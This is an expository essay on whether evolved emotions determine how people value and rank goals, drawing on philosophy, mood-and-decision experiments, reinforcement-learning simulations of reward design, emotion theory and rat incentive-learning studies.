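# How Human Emotions Shape the Value of Goals, and What This Means for Artificial Agents

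## What is the claim that emotions determine how goals are valued?

People have more goals than they have time to pursue, so they rank them, often without noticing. One hypothesis about human motivation is that the value a person assigns to a goal depends on evolved emotional systems, and that changing those systems would change which goals the person values. An emotional system is the brain machinery that produces a family of emotions or motivations, such as the fear and vigilance that a threat triggers.

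Philosophers have defended versions of this idea for nearly three centuries, and psychologists have tested parts of it by putting people in a mood and watching what they choose. AI researchers have taken it up because an artificial agent also needs a way to rank outcomes. Opponents argue that the goal comes first and the emotion follows. On their view, a man fears losing his job because he already wants to keep it. Watching people won't settle this, since fear for the job and attachment to it appear together on either view.

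### Choosing a goal and choosing the means

Goal evaluation is the process of judging how much a possible outcome is worth pursuing, as distinct from working out how to reach it. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday and could either visit her father, who lives two hours away, or catch up on overdue work. If she decides to visit him, she can choose between train and car by checking the timetable, the fuel price and the traffic. Facts also bear on whether to visit him at all, since he may be ill or the deadline may be flexible, but once she has the facts she still has to judge how much each outcome is worth to her.

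Shenhav observes in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that models of thought and action mostly start from a goal someone has already set, such as an experimenter's instruction or the points in a video game. They explain much less well how a person writing a grant application knows that this is the right goal to have now, rather than getting a snack or going to the gym.

Goals and means are also harder to separate than the Saturday case suggests. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition*, a philosophical account of how human and artificial agents assess value, points out that agents use values both to select goals and to decide whether a plan is worth its side effects. In his example, a friend offers you vanilla ice cream if you eat a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal but is still a poor one, because ice cream is worth much less after a pickle. Emotions could therefore change which means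 people choose without changing their goals, so a change in behaviour is not enough to establish the hypothesis.

Much of what people call a goal is really a means, too. Pollock describes a woman who longs for foreign travel, finally goes, and finds the flights tedious, the food unpleasant and the crowds of strangers frightening. Her desire evaporates. Nothing in her emotional make-up had to change for that to happen; she had a false belief about what travel would be like. He thinks desires of this kind answer to something more basic, a feeling of satisfaction with one's current situation, and that this feeling can shift while beliefs stay put. A person having a tooth filled likes his situation less than he will tomorrow, although he believes the same things about the world on both days. (One could reply that a belief has changed after all, namely the belief about what is happening *now*.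 The case is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate feeling from belief.)

### Feelings, drives and rewards

Affect is any feeling state, however mild, that varies in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how energized the person feels). Shenhav counts even a moderately good feeling about one's lunch as affect, so people are always in some affective state.

Emotions are more specific than good or bad feeling. An emotion, such as fear or anger, is a coordinated change in feeling, attention, body and readiness to act. Two emotions with the same valence can push judgment in opposite directions, which a theory based only on good and bad feeling would not capture. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes experiments in which fearful people made pessimistic judgments about future events while angry people made optimistic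 ones, though both emotions are unpleasant. A meta-analysis, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk* (2022), also supports the view that different emotions have different effects.

An innate drive is an inherited tendency to find certain things rewarding or aversive, such as food when hungry. Pollock argues that hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain can change how much someone likes a situation before the person has formed any belief about it. He also allows for a few simple inherited responses to the outside world, such as a field mouse's fear of a hawk's shadow. But nobody could inherit a taste for democracy, because nobody inherits the concept. On his account, people come to value such things through a long chain of learned associations that starts from the bodily drives. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore hold that people inherit only the mechanisms that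 make some goals attractive once they have learned about them, and not the goals themselves.

The last two terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Reward is the immediate signal that something good or bad has happened to the agent. A value function is an estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a given situation:

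value of a situation = expected sum of the rewards that follow it

According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has likened emotions to a value function, which forecasts how things will go. An evening of revision before an exam, for example, brings little immediate reward but may have high value, and a third drink may be the reverse. Emotions might equally well resemble the reward, in which case they would teach a person what to want.

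### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together three claims:

1. People's estimates of value depend on affect.
2. The systems that produce the affect are products of evolution.
3. Changing those systems changes which goals a person ranks highest, and not only the person's mood or choice of means.

None of these claims follows from the others. Estimates of value could depend on feelings that people mostly learn from their culture. Evolved feelings could accompany valuation without influencing it. Affect could also enter every estimate of value without changing the ranking. If a dulled mood lowered the value of every goal by a fifth, the person would want each one less, but in the same order as before. The ranking could even change for a reason that has little to do with value, such as fear leading people to expect failure and give up goals they still prize.

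The first part of the claim is that value depends on affect. Shenhav sorts existing theories by the role they give to feeling. In some, people learn values from how outcomes felt. In others, feelings at the moment of choice are inputs to the decision, or they drive a separate, more impulsive system that competes with deliberation. In still others, feelings only register value. Regret, for example, registers the value a person passed up and has no further effect. If these last theories are right, blocking the feeling should leave the valuation intact, so people with flattened affect who still valued and pursued the same things as before would count against the claim. A correlation between feeling and choice wouldn't help either side, since both predict one.

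The evolutionary claim would be weaker if emotional responses turned out to depend entirely on upbringing and culture, with no common core across people and no counterpart in other mammals. How likely that is depends partly on what an emotion is, and researchers disagree. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, list the main theories of fear. Some researchers treat it as a built-in programme with its own facial expression and bodily response, or as a functional state that drives defensive behaviour such as fleeing. Others think the mind constructs each episode of fear from past experience. On this constructionist view, people might inherit little more than valence and arousal, and the evolutionary claim would be much stronger for hunger and pain than for fear.

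A person whose emotions changed a great deal while their goals stayed in the same order would be evidence against the claim that emotions determine how goals are ranked. Fear of flying is a small-scale example. Lerner and colleagues cite it as a case of emotion making a decision worse, because someone afraid to fly may drive instead, and driving the same distance is far more dangerous. But if a man drives to his sister's wedding because he is afraid to fly, his fear has changed how he travels, while his goal is still to attend the wedding.

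### Weak and strong versions

In the weak version of the hypothesis, emotion is one of several inputs to value. Lerner and colleagues propose a model of this kind, which adds emotional inputs to the traditional ones from rational-choice theory. In the strong version, nothing has value without emotion. A person without any affect could still predict what would happen but would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Shenhav's theory that affect is the only form of value driving action is an example of the strong version.

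The strong version of the claim comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that people use reason to find out what causes what, but that this knowledge doesn't move anyone who is indifferent to the result. He therefore calls reason the "slave of the passions". In his view, a passion ends when the belief behind it is shown to be false, as when a person stops longing for a fruit after learning that it tastes bad. But many passions, including benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

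Evidence that moods influence choices supports the weak version of the claim but gives almost no support to the strong one. A single clear case of someone valuing a goal without any affect would refute only the strong version. Such a case is hard to identify, because if calm passions and faint, near-neutral feelings all count as affect, a defender can answer every apparent counterexample by saying that the feeling was too mild to notice. The strong version is worth testing only if its defenders commit in advance to some independent sign of affect, such as a bodily measure or a self-report, and accept the result when that sign is missing.

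### An invented example: the business or the job

Suppose a woman is choosing between starting a business and taking a safe job, and cares about two things, security and achievement. She scores each option on both, multiplies each score by a weight for how much she cares about that goal, and adds the results. (People don't really calculate this way, and the numbers are made up only to show where an emotion could affect the decision.) When she is calm, security has a weight of 1 and achievement 1.2. Then something frightens her, and the weight on security rises to 1.5.

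| Option | Security score | Achievement score | Total when calm | Total when afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a business | 2 | 8 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Take the safe job | 7 | 3 | 10.6 | 14.1 |

She starts the business when she is calm but takes the job when she is afraid, even though her beliefs about how secure and fulfilling each would be have not changed. The business scores five points higher than the job on achievement and five points lower on security, so her choice depends on which of the two she cares about more. She switches to the job when the weight on security passes 1.2.

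Fear could instead change her beliefs while the weights stay at their calm values. She starts to doubt that the business will achieve much, so its achievement score drops from 8 to 7. Its total falls to 10.4, the job stays at 10.6, and she takes the job. An observer would see the same fear and the same choice as when the weights changed. But only the change in weights supports the idea that emotions set the value of goals, because the change in scores means that fear distorted her forecast. To test the hypothesis, experimenters have to distinguish the two by holding beliefs fixed or measuring them.

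Raghunathan and Pham (1999), in *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, tested something close to the invented case. They had 73 students read and imagine one of three stories: an urgent call from a doctor that hints at cancer, the sudden death of their mother, or an ordinary day. The students then chose between a job with high pay and low security and one with average pay and high security. Of the anxious students, 32% chose the high-paying, insecure job, compared with 56% of the neutral students and 78% of the sad ones. On a seven-point scale of what had mattered more, from pay to security, the anxious group averaged 5.04, the neutral group 3.96 and the sad group 2.57. The moods seem to have changed how much weight the students gave to pay and security, but the researchers did not ask how likely the students thought they were to lose the insecure job, and anxious students might well have put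 the odds higher.

Gambles with stated odds avoid some of this problem. In another of their experiments, Raghunathan and Pham offered a choice between a 6-in-10 chance of $5 and a 3-in-10 chance of $10. Among students choosing for themselves, 59% of the sad and 27% of the anxious chose the $10 gamble. Among students choosing for someone else, 29% of the sad and 20% of the anxious did, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If anxiety had only made the $10 gamble seem less likely to pay, it should have done so for the other person's gamble too, so this is some evidence for the value route. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant for the choices students made.

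Kuhnen and Knutson, in *The Influence of Affect on Beliefs, Preferences and Financial Decisions*, measured beliefs directly. Each of 28 participants made 90 choices between a bond that paid a sure $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained three times in four and a bad one once in four, and participants had to work out which kind they faced. Before each choice they saw an unrelated picture that was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and after each choice they stated how probable it was that the stock was good. Unpleasant pictures made people 7% less likely to pick the stock than neutral ones did, even after accounting for their stated beliefs. Emotion appeared to affect beliefs as well, since people discounted news that conflicted with the choice they had just made.

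Fear seems to make people avoid risk both by making bad outcomes seem more likely and by making them seem worse, and the two effects may be about equally strong. Wake and colleagues pooled 136 results from 9,544 people and found a modest average correlation between fear and avoiding risk (0.22), though results varied widely and a few studies found the opposite relationship. Fear was linked to almost the same degree with how likely people thought a bad outcome was and how bad they thought it would be.

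Most of these experiments use what Lerner and colleagues call incidental emotion, a feeling left over from something unrelated to the decision. Integral emotion arises from the choice itself, like dread at the thought of running a business. In a multidisciplinary review, Pham concludes that incidental emotions distort beliefs, while people often use their integral emotions as proxies for value. If that is right, frightening someone with a story about a doctor is an indirect way to test a hypothesis that is mainly about integral emotion. The stock-and-bond choices did not test how people rank goals, because both assets were ways of making money.

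## Why would evolution tie the evaluation of goals to emotions?

Natural selection favours animals that leave many surviving descendants, but no animal can use that as a guide to action. As Sotala (2016) notes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, organisms cannot directly observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, which is roughly their contribution to later generations. A deer can tell within minutes whether the grass in a clearing is good, but it never learns how grazing there affected the number of offspring it had. But it can inherit a nervous system that registers some events, such as injury or an empty stomach, as bad and others as good, and then learn to seek the good ones. Deer in which these signals happened to match what helped them breed would have left more young, and the signals would have spread.

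*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that at least one evaluative signal must be innate. Pleasure and pain are not features of the physical environment, so an animal needs some mechanism that sorts conditions into good and bad. If the animal learned that mechanism, it needed an earlier one to evaluate the learning, and if it learned that one too, it needed another before it. The chain can end only at an evaluation the animal did not learn.

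This argument seems sound, but it doesn't fully support the hypothesis. A few innate drives, such as hunger and pain, might be enough to stop the regress. The argument also doesn't show that the animal must feel the evaluation, or that evaluations must come in distinct kinds such as fear and anger.

Too few inherited signals can still be a problem. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. The agents lost interest in mating, but this stopped happening when the researchers added a reward for every mating.

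### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the evolutionary argument into a definition. Take an agent that learns from experience, and a range of environments into which it might be born. Give it a reward function r, a rule that assigns a number to what happens to it. The agent lives out its life in one environment, trying to collect as much reward as it can, and produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. A fitness function F then scores the history, for instance by counting offspring. The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives the best score on average:

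r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here E is the average over the environments and the histories the agent produces in them when it learns from r. The agent pursues r and never observes F.

In this framework, natural selection can build in only what holds across environments, such as that food is good, so each agent has to learn for itself where the food is. In reinforcement learning terms, the agent inherits a reward function and learns a value function. If emotions are more like a value function, as Sutskever suggested, animals would have to learn much of what they feel.

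In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested whether the best reward is fitness itself. They simulated a bird that lives in three short dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird builds a model of its world and always takes the action that the model predicts will bring the most reward, but the model doesn't account for where the bird has just been.

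The researchers searched over reward functions that combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, which meant taking an action the bird hadn't taken recently in that place.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

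A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, which kept the bird searching.

The best reward differs from fitness here because it makes up for the bird's limitations. An agent with unlimited time, a stable world and an adequate memory could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has. Agents without that understanding do better if they also care about intermediate things like food and sex.

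The researchers included novelty because they expected it to help, and they found the weights by computer search rather than simulated evolution. So the result shows that selection would favour a taste for novelty if one arose. Real animals do seem to have one. The same article reviews experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and notes that children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

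The strength of an inherited reward matters, as well as what it rewards. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but could not eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than no penalty. Agents with too strong an aversion to thirst stayed hydrated but ate too little. Selection would therefore act on how much weight an animal gives to one need relative to another, which is close to the hypothesis about people's goals.

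### Simulated animals that inherit their values

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already let a simulated form of evolution do the searching. Their world contained plants, walls, carnivores and trees that gave shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network turned what the agent perceived into a single number for how good its situation was. The agent inherited this network and could not change it. An action network chose the agent's moves, and it learned from the change in the evaluation:

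learning signal = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If an agent's evaluation network produced a higher number after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances. The simulation had no built-in rule that plants were good or carnivores bad. An agent whose network rated nearby carnivores highly would learn to approach them, and would be unlikely to pass that network on. Populations that combined learning with evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

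The original work included no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat it. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world and ran each design 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps each. Populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps with both learning and evolution, 1,015 with learning alone, 837 with evolution alone, and 864 with random movement.

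The ranking matches the original finding, but inheritance improved on learning alone by only about 6%, and evolution without learning did slightly worse than chance. Short runs may partly explain this, because evolution needs many generations and Ackley and Littman followed one population for millions of steps. The agent's design mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, survival rose by about 200 steps.

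Ackley and Littman's long simulation run also produced an effect researchers call shielding. Once agents inherited a tendency to make good moves, a faulty evaluation network did them little harm, so selection stopped correcting it. Selection keeps an inherited sense of good and bad accurate only while behaviour depends on it.

Batali and Grundy objected that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's own health and energy as inputs. Those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced, so evolution only had to favour networks that rated more of each as better. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents no such inputs, and in some of their simulated worlds the populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. These evaluations were systematically distorted, and, as with the bird, some of the distortions made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.

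None of these agents had anything we would ordinarily call an emotion. *Affect and Agent Control* (Scheutz and Sloman, 2001) came a little closer, defining affective states by what they do. When a belief-like state doesn't match the world, the system changes the state, whereas when a desire-like state doesn't match, the system tries to change the world. The paper counts desire-like states as affective, so a system can have affective states in this sense without feeling anything.

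One study compared two kinds of agent that searched for food while avoiding deadly objects. One kind always went for food. The other had a "hunger" state that drew it more strongly to food when its energy was low. When the two kinds were kept apart in the most dangerous world, an average of 8.0 agents with hunger survived, compared with 0.2 of those without it. When both kinds shared a world, the agents without hunger died out in nearly every run.

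The advantage of hunger depended on reproduction. When the agents could not reproduce, the ones without hunger usually did slightly better. Agents that ignored food when full spread out more, which mainly helped their offspring, who had fewer competitors nearby.

Hunger could also evolve, though not reliably. Scheutz and Sloman let mutation alter the link between energy and the pull of food, starting from random values. The useful link evolved in five of ten runs in the safest world and in two of ten in a fairly dangerous one. In the two most dangerous worlds, no agents with the mutable link survived. When agents needed water as well as food, those without affective states could hardly survive even on their own. This result is the most relevant to ranking goals because an agent with two needs has to decide which to meet first.

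### Emotions as programs that coordinate other programs

Hunger and thirst track quantities that the body can measure. The body has no such measure of betrayal or the loss of an ally, although both could have affected our ancestors' fitness. Sotala suggests that emotions help by grouping situations that look nothing alike. For example, losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have no physical feature in common, but people can see both as the loss of something valued and respond with sadness.

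John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, developed the best-known account of why such responses would evolve. They describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates, sleeping and detecting predators. These programs can conflict even when each works well. For example, someone who falls asleep on schedule while a predator approaches could be killed. Tooby and Cosmides argue that an emotion is a higher-level program that prevents such conflicts by switching some programs on and others off, in a combination that suited a situation our ancestors often faced.

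Their example is a person walking alone at night who begins to suspect that someone is following. Fear sharpens hearing and directs attention to small sounds. The person starts to sort places into safe and dangerous, and now avoids a familiar shortcut. The person also remembers things that seemed unimportant earlier, such as a stranger's odd look. The heart and digestion change as the body prepares to hide, run or fight. Safety becomes the most important goal, while hunger, thirst and the wish to impress a potential partner fade.

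If this account is right, fear evolved to change both beliefs and the weights people put on goals. That would explain why experimenters have found it so hard to separate the two effects, and why fear and anger affect judgments of risk so differently. But the night walk is an illustration, not an experiment, and the change of goals in it is brief, since the person will want dinner again once home. A defender of the hypothesis still has to show that emotions shape what people value over months and years.

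Tooby and Cosmides have a proposal about longer-lasting effects. They think the mind stores internal regulatory variables, which are running estimates that many decisions draw on, and that some emotions exist to reset them. One is the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. Person A helps person B when

ratio × benefit to B > cost to A

With a ratio of 0.5, A will give up any amount below 5 units to provide B with 10. If B then does A an unexpected kindness, A's gratitude raises the ratio, perhaps to 0.8, and A will now give up nearly 8. A's beliefs about what each of them would gain or lose haven't changed, but B's welfare has become a more valuable goal for A. This is the kind of change the hypothesis predicts, though psychologists can only infer the ratio from people's choices.

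In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp drew on studies of animal brains to argue that all mammals inherit a set of emotional systems, located mostly in evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. He eventually settled on seven, and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. Some AI researchers have proposed these systems as a starting point for an AI's values.

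| System | What it motivates |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring and pursuing things the animal needs |
| RAGE | Attacking when restrained or frustrated |
| FEAR | Freezing or fleeing from danger |
| LUST | Sexual behaviour |
| CARE | Looking after young |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Calling out and seeking contact after separation |
| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble play |

Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation. A current in the right part of the brain makes an animal attack, flee or explore in an organised way, and the animal will usually work to turn the current on or off. The animal's effort to control the current matters more for the hypothesis than the movements do, because it shows that the animal seeks or avoids the activity of these circuits. Panksepp also found that rats still played after their cortex, the brain's outer layer, was removed shortly after birth, so play probably doesn't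 depend on sophisticated learned concepts, at least in rats.

### Shame and pride across cultures

The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues argue that shame and pride also evolved, although they aren't on Panksepp's list and look like good candidates for cultural inventions. Our ancestors depended on help from their group, so an act that lowered a person's standing harmed them beyond its immediate result. On this theory, shame helps people anticipate how much an act would lower them in others' eyes, and pride helps them anticipate how much it would raise them.

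If shame is a forecast, it should be strongest for the acts that other people condemn most. In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (2018), Sznycer and colleagues tested this with 899 people in 15 small-scale communities around the world. Some participants rated how badly they would think of someone who, for example, stole or was lazy. Others rated how much shame they would feel if they were that person. Within each community, the two sets of ratings were correlated, at 0.84 on average. An earlier study, *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (2017), tested the same idea for pride, with 2,085 people in 16 countries and 25 acts or traits. Pride correlated with how highly people in the same country valued those acts or traits at 0.82 on average, and with how highly people in other countries valued them at 0.75.

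These correlations are very high, partly because the researchers averaged over many people before comparing acts. Averaging removes individual differences, so one person's shame would be much harder to predict. If a culture taught its members what to be ashamed of, their shame would also closely match local opinion. The match with foreign opinion is harder to explain this way, but every society may teach the same lesson about theft and laziness because they cause trouble everywhere. The studies, in which participants rated imagined events, support the idea that shame and pride carry information about value, but they did not test whether a change in either emotion changes what people pursue.

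### The case against inherited emotions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that evolution built a separate system for each emotion. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that if fear were an inherited program, episodes of fear should resemble one another in the body and brain, and differ from episodes of anger. Decades of measurement have not found a reliable pattern of this kind. Heart rate may rise or fall in fear, and studies that pool many brain scans have not found a region that is active in only one emotion.

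Barrett takes the constructionist view of emotion. On her account, people inherit affect, which comes from the brain's constant regulation of the body, but learn concepts such as "fear" and "anger" from the people around them. The brain uses these concepts to interpret what the body is doing and prepare a response. Barrett was once coming down with flu while on a date with a man she hadn't much wanted to see. Her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, and she concluded that she was attracted to him. She believes her brain made a real experience of attraction out of the symptoms, and that she had not mistaken illness for an emotion.

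She also draws on a study in which Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in northern Namibia to sort photographs of posed faces by emotion. Their piles did not match the categories Americans used. This weakens the case for universal facial expressions, but it is weaker evidence about feelings, because people could share an emotion and still read faces differently.

Evolutionary psychologists reply that they never predicted a single bodily signature. They expect a program for danger to slow the heart of an animal that freezes and speed up the heart of one that runs. This is reasonable, but if any bodily pattern can count as fear, bodily measurements can't confirm that fear is one program. Panksepp's stimulation experiments avoid this problem because the researcher activates the circuit directly. Barrett answers that those experiments produce behaviours such as freezing or attacking,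 and that calling these fear or rage is the scientist's interpretation.

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for tracing the brain circuits that respond to threats, makes a related objection from animal research. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he proposes that mammals inherit survival circuits for defence, feeding, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction. He thinks these circuits don't produce feelings by themselves, and that conscious fear arises when other parts of the brain, mainly in the cortex, represent that one is in danger. He points out that people's bodies can react to a threatening picture shown too briefly for them to notice, even though they report no fear. He also thinks the distinction helps explain why drugs that make rats less timid have often disappointed as treatments for human anxiety.

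Barrett and LeDoux object to different parts of the hypothesis. Barrett disputes that the systems behind fear, anger or shame are products of evolution, but she does not dispute that affect influences value. LeDoux accepts that the circuits are inherited but doubts that feelings give goals their value. A defensive circuit could make safety more important to an animal without the animal feeling afraid. This is compatible with the hypothesis if "emotional system" means only the circuits, but it would contradict the strong version, because the circuits would assign value without affect.

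### What is left if people inherit only affect

The argument from fitness still holds even if Barrett is right that people inherit only affect and bodily drives such as hunger. It requires only an inherited signal of good and bad, and a single number was enough for the simulated bird.

If emotions are learned interpretations rather than inherited programs, people's goals would still depend on evolved systems, but evolution would explain much less about which goals they prefer. An inherited fear program should push most people under threat towards security, whatever their culture. If fear is learned, two women choosing between a business and a safe job could interpret the same pounding heart differently. One might feel dread and take the job, while the other feels excitement and starts the business. A drug that changed their body chemistry would alter how strongly each of them felt, but its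 effect on their goals would depend on the concepts each had learned. The same drug could therefore strengthen one woman's preference for the job and the other's preference for the business.

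## How does the brain assign a value to a goal?

A rat may press a lever that delivers food because it wants the food, because pressing has become automatic, or because the lever itself has become attractive. The movements can look identical in all three cases, but they show how much the rat values the food only in the first.

### Cues, habits and goals

In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) distinguish Pavlovian responses, habits and goal-directed actions. A Pavlovian response is a reaction to a cue that predicts something important, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has often come before food. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers because reward has followed it many times, as when a woman absent-mindedly drives to the office on her day off. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action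 will bring about and how much that outcome is worth, as when she sets out to see her father because she misses him.

Experimenters separate habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for sugar water. Then, away from the lever, they make sugar water less valuable to the rat, either by letting it drink its fill or by making it ill after drinking. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering sugar water. If the rat presses less than rats whose sugar water has kept its value, it was pressing to get the sugar water, but if it presses just as much, it was acting from habit. They withhold the sugar water during this test because the rat could otherwise learn that pressing now produces something unpleasant, which would weaken even a habit.

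Rats with moderate training usually press less after devaluation, while rats with much more training often keep pressing as much as before. People respond to devaluation too. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) describes how people who have eaten one food until they are full rate its pleasantness at zero and stop working for it, though they usually still want other foods.

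Someone whose emotions have changed might therefore keep pursuing old goals for a while out of habit. If they still go to work every morning, for example, that is weak evidence that they still value the job.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

In the 1980s the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues at Cambridge found that hunger often does not directly raise the value of food, nor thirst the value of water.

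Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned sugar water and the other earned dry food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without either reward. Rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty favoured the action that used to earn sugar water, which relieves thirst, unlike the pellets. Rats without that experience showed no preference.

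Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested whether the same is true when thirst goes away. They gave 32 rats a flavoured, sugary drink on three days. Half the rats had it after 22.5 hours without water, and the other half had it after drinking freely. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. For the test, in which the lever no longer produced anything, the researchers kept half of each group thirsty and let the others drink as much water as they liked.

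| State when first given the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Quenching a rat's thirst reduced its pressing only if the rat had once tried the drink when it wasn't thirsty. Rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty pressed at least as hard as rats that still were. (Their 107% looks surprisingly high, but the gap between them and the thirsty rats could be due to chance.)

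The rats might have learned to associate the drink with the cage rather than with the lever. To check this, Lopez and colleagues trained another 24 rats to earn one drink with the lever and a different drink with the chain. Each rat had first tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. The researchers then gave the rats free access to water and tested them. The rats worked less at the action that had earned the drink they had first tried while not thirsty. The cage was the same for both actions, so the rats must have used their knowledge of which action led to which drink.

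Dickinson and his colleagues call this process incentive learning. It also occurs with outcomes other than food and drink. Lopez and colleagues describe rats that learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room and kept avoiding it in a cold one until they had felt its warmth while cold. Even acting on very basic needs seems to require incentive learning. According to Burton and Balleine, young rats deprived of food looked for it only if they had already eaten while hungry, and the same was true of water and thirst.

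A rat may inherit a body that makes water pleasant during thirst, yet may still have to learn that water is worth seeking when it is thirsty. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) likewise notes that learning plays a key role in knowing which bodily states make an outcome worth pursuing.

### Does the value come from a feeling?

Being full does not change the value of a food as a goal for a rat until the rat has eaten that food while full. This is true even though the rat's body registers that it is full and the rat knows what the lever produces, which seems to be all the information it needs. Burton and Balleine think this is because the representation of a goal has no direct connection to the brain's systems for hunger and thirst. When an animal eats or drinks something, those systems produce an emotional response, which the animal associates with what it is consuming. The goal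 then takes its value from the remembered response.

Some evidence suggests that this response is close to pleasure. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues at sweet tastes, as human babies do, and gape at bitter ones. These reactions to food are more positive when the rats are hungry. Relieving a need is also a poor reward when the animal tastes nothing. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. Some never learned to press it, and others earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but only walked to a place where it would enter their stomachs directly.

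These findings fit the hypothesis well because they suggest that a goal's value depends on how it has felt to achieve it, but the incentive learning experiments do not quite establish this. They show that a rat has to consume the outcome before updating its value, and consuming it provides information as well as feeling. A system without feelings might also need to sample an outcome in a new state before updating its value. Testing the role of feeling would require changing how pleasant the outcome is while keeping the rat's contact with it the same.

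Rats also do not always need to consume a reward again before a change in its value affects their behavior. When they learn an action while thirsty and later become hungry, their hunger affects their choices directly. The psychologist Robert Rescorla reported that making rats ill to devalue a food could reduce their efforts to get it, even if they had not tasted it since. One attempt to replicate the hunger-to-thirst experiment failed, probably just because the sugar water was so dilute that the rats treated it as ordinary water, which they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

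### Wanting salt before tasting it

The body can lose sodium dangerously fast, but laboratory rats eat enough salt that they never run short. Researchers can therefore make a rat sodium-deficient for the first time in its life and see what it does before it has had a chance to learn.

In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) recorded neurons in rats' ventral pallidum, a small region deep in the brain through which many reward signals pass. The rats had learned that one tone was followed by a squirt of sugar water into the mouth, and another by a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, which they hated. A control tone was followed by nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. The researchers then injected drugs that made the rats crave sodium, and played the tones again without giving any salt or sugar. The salt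 tone now produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while the response to the other tones did not increase.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the same reversal in behaviour. A metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound signalled the salty squirt. Twelve rats learned to turn away from it, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After the injections, the rats went straight to the lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found salt that strong disgusting. Their interest in a lever that signalled sugar stayed the same, and they still ignored a lever that signalled nothing. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever became partly repellent again.

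In these experiments, a bodily state changed what the rats were drawn to without any new experience of the outcome, the opposite of what Lopez and colleagues found. Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the cue. A cue that brings salt to mind can become attractive as soon as the body needs salt, whereas a rat choosing an action relies on its memory of how good the outcome was, and these rats remember salt as horrible. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats in the same new state did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

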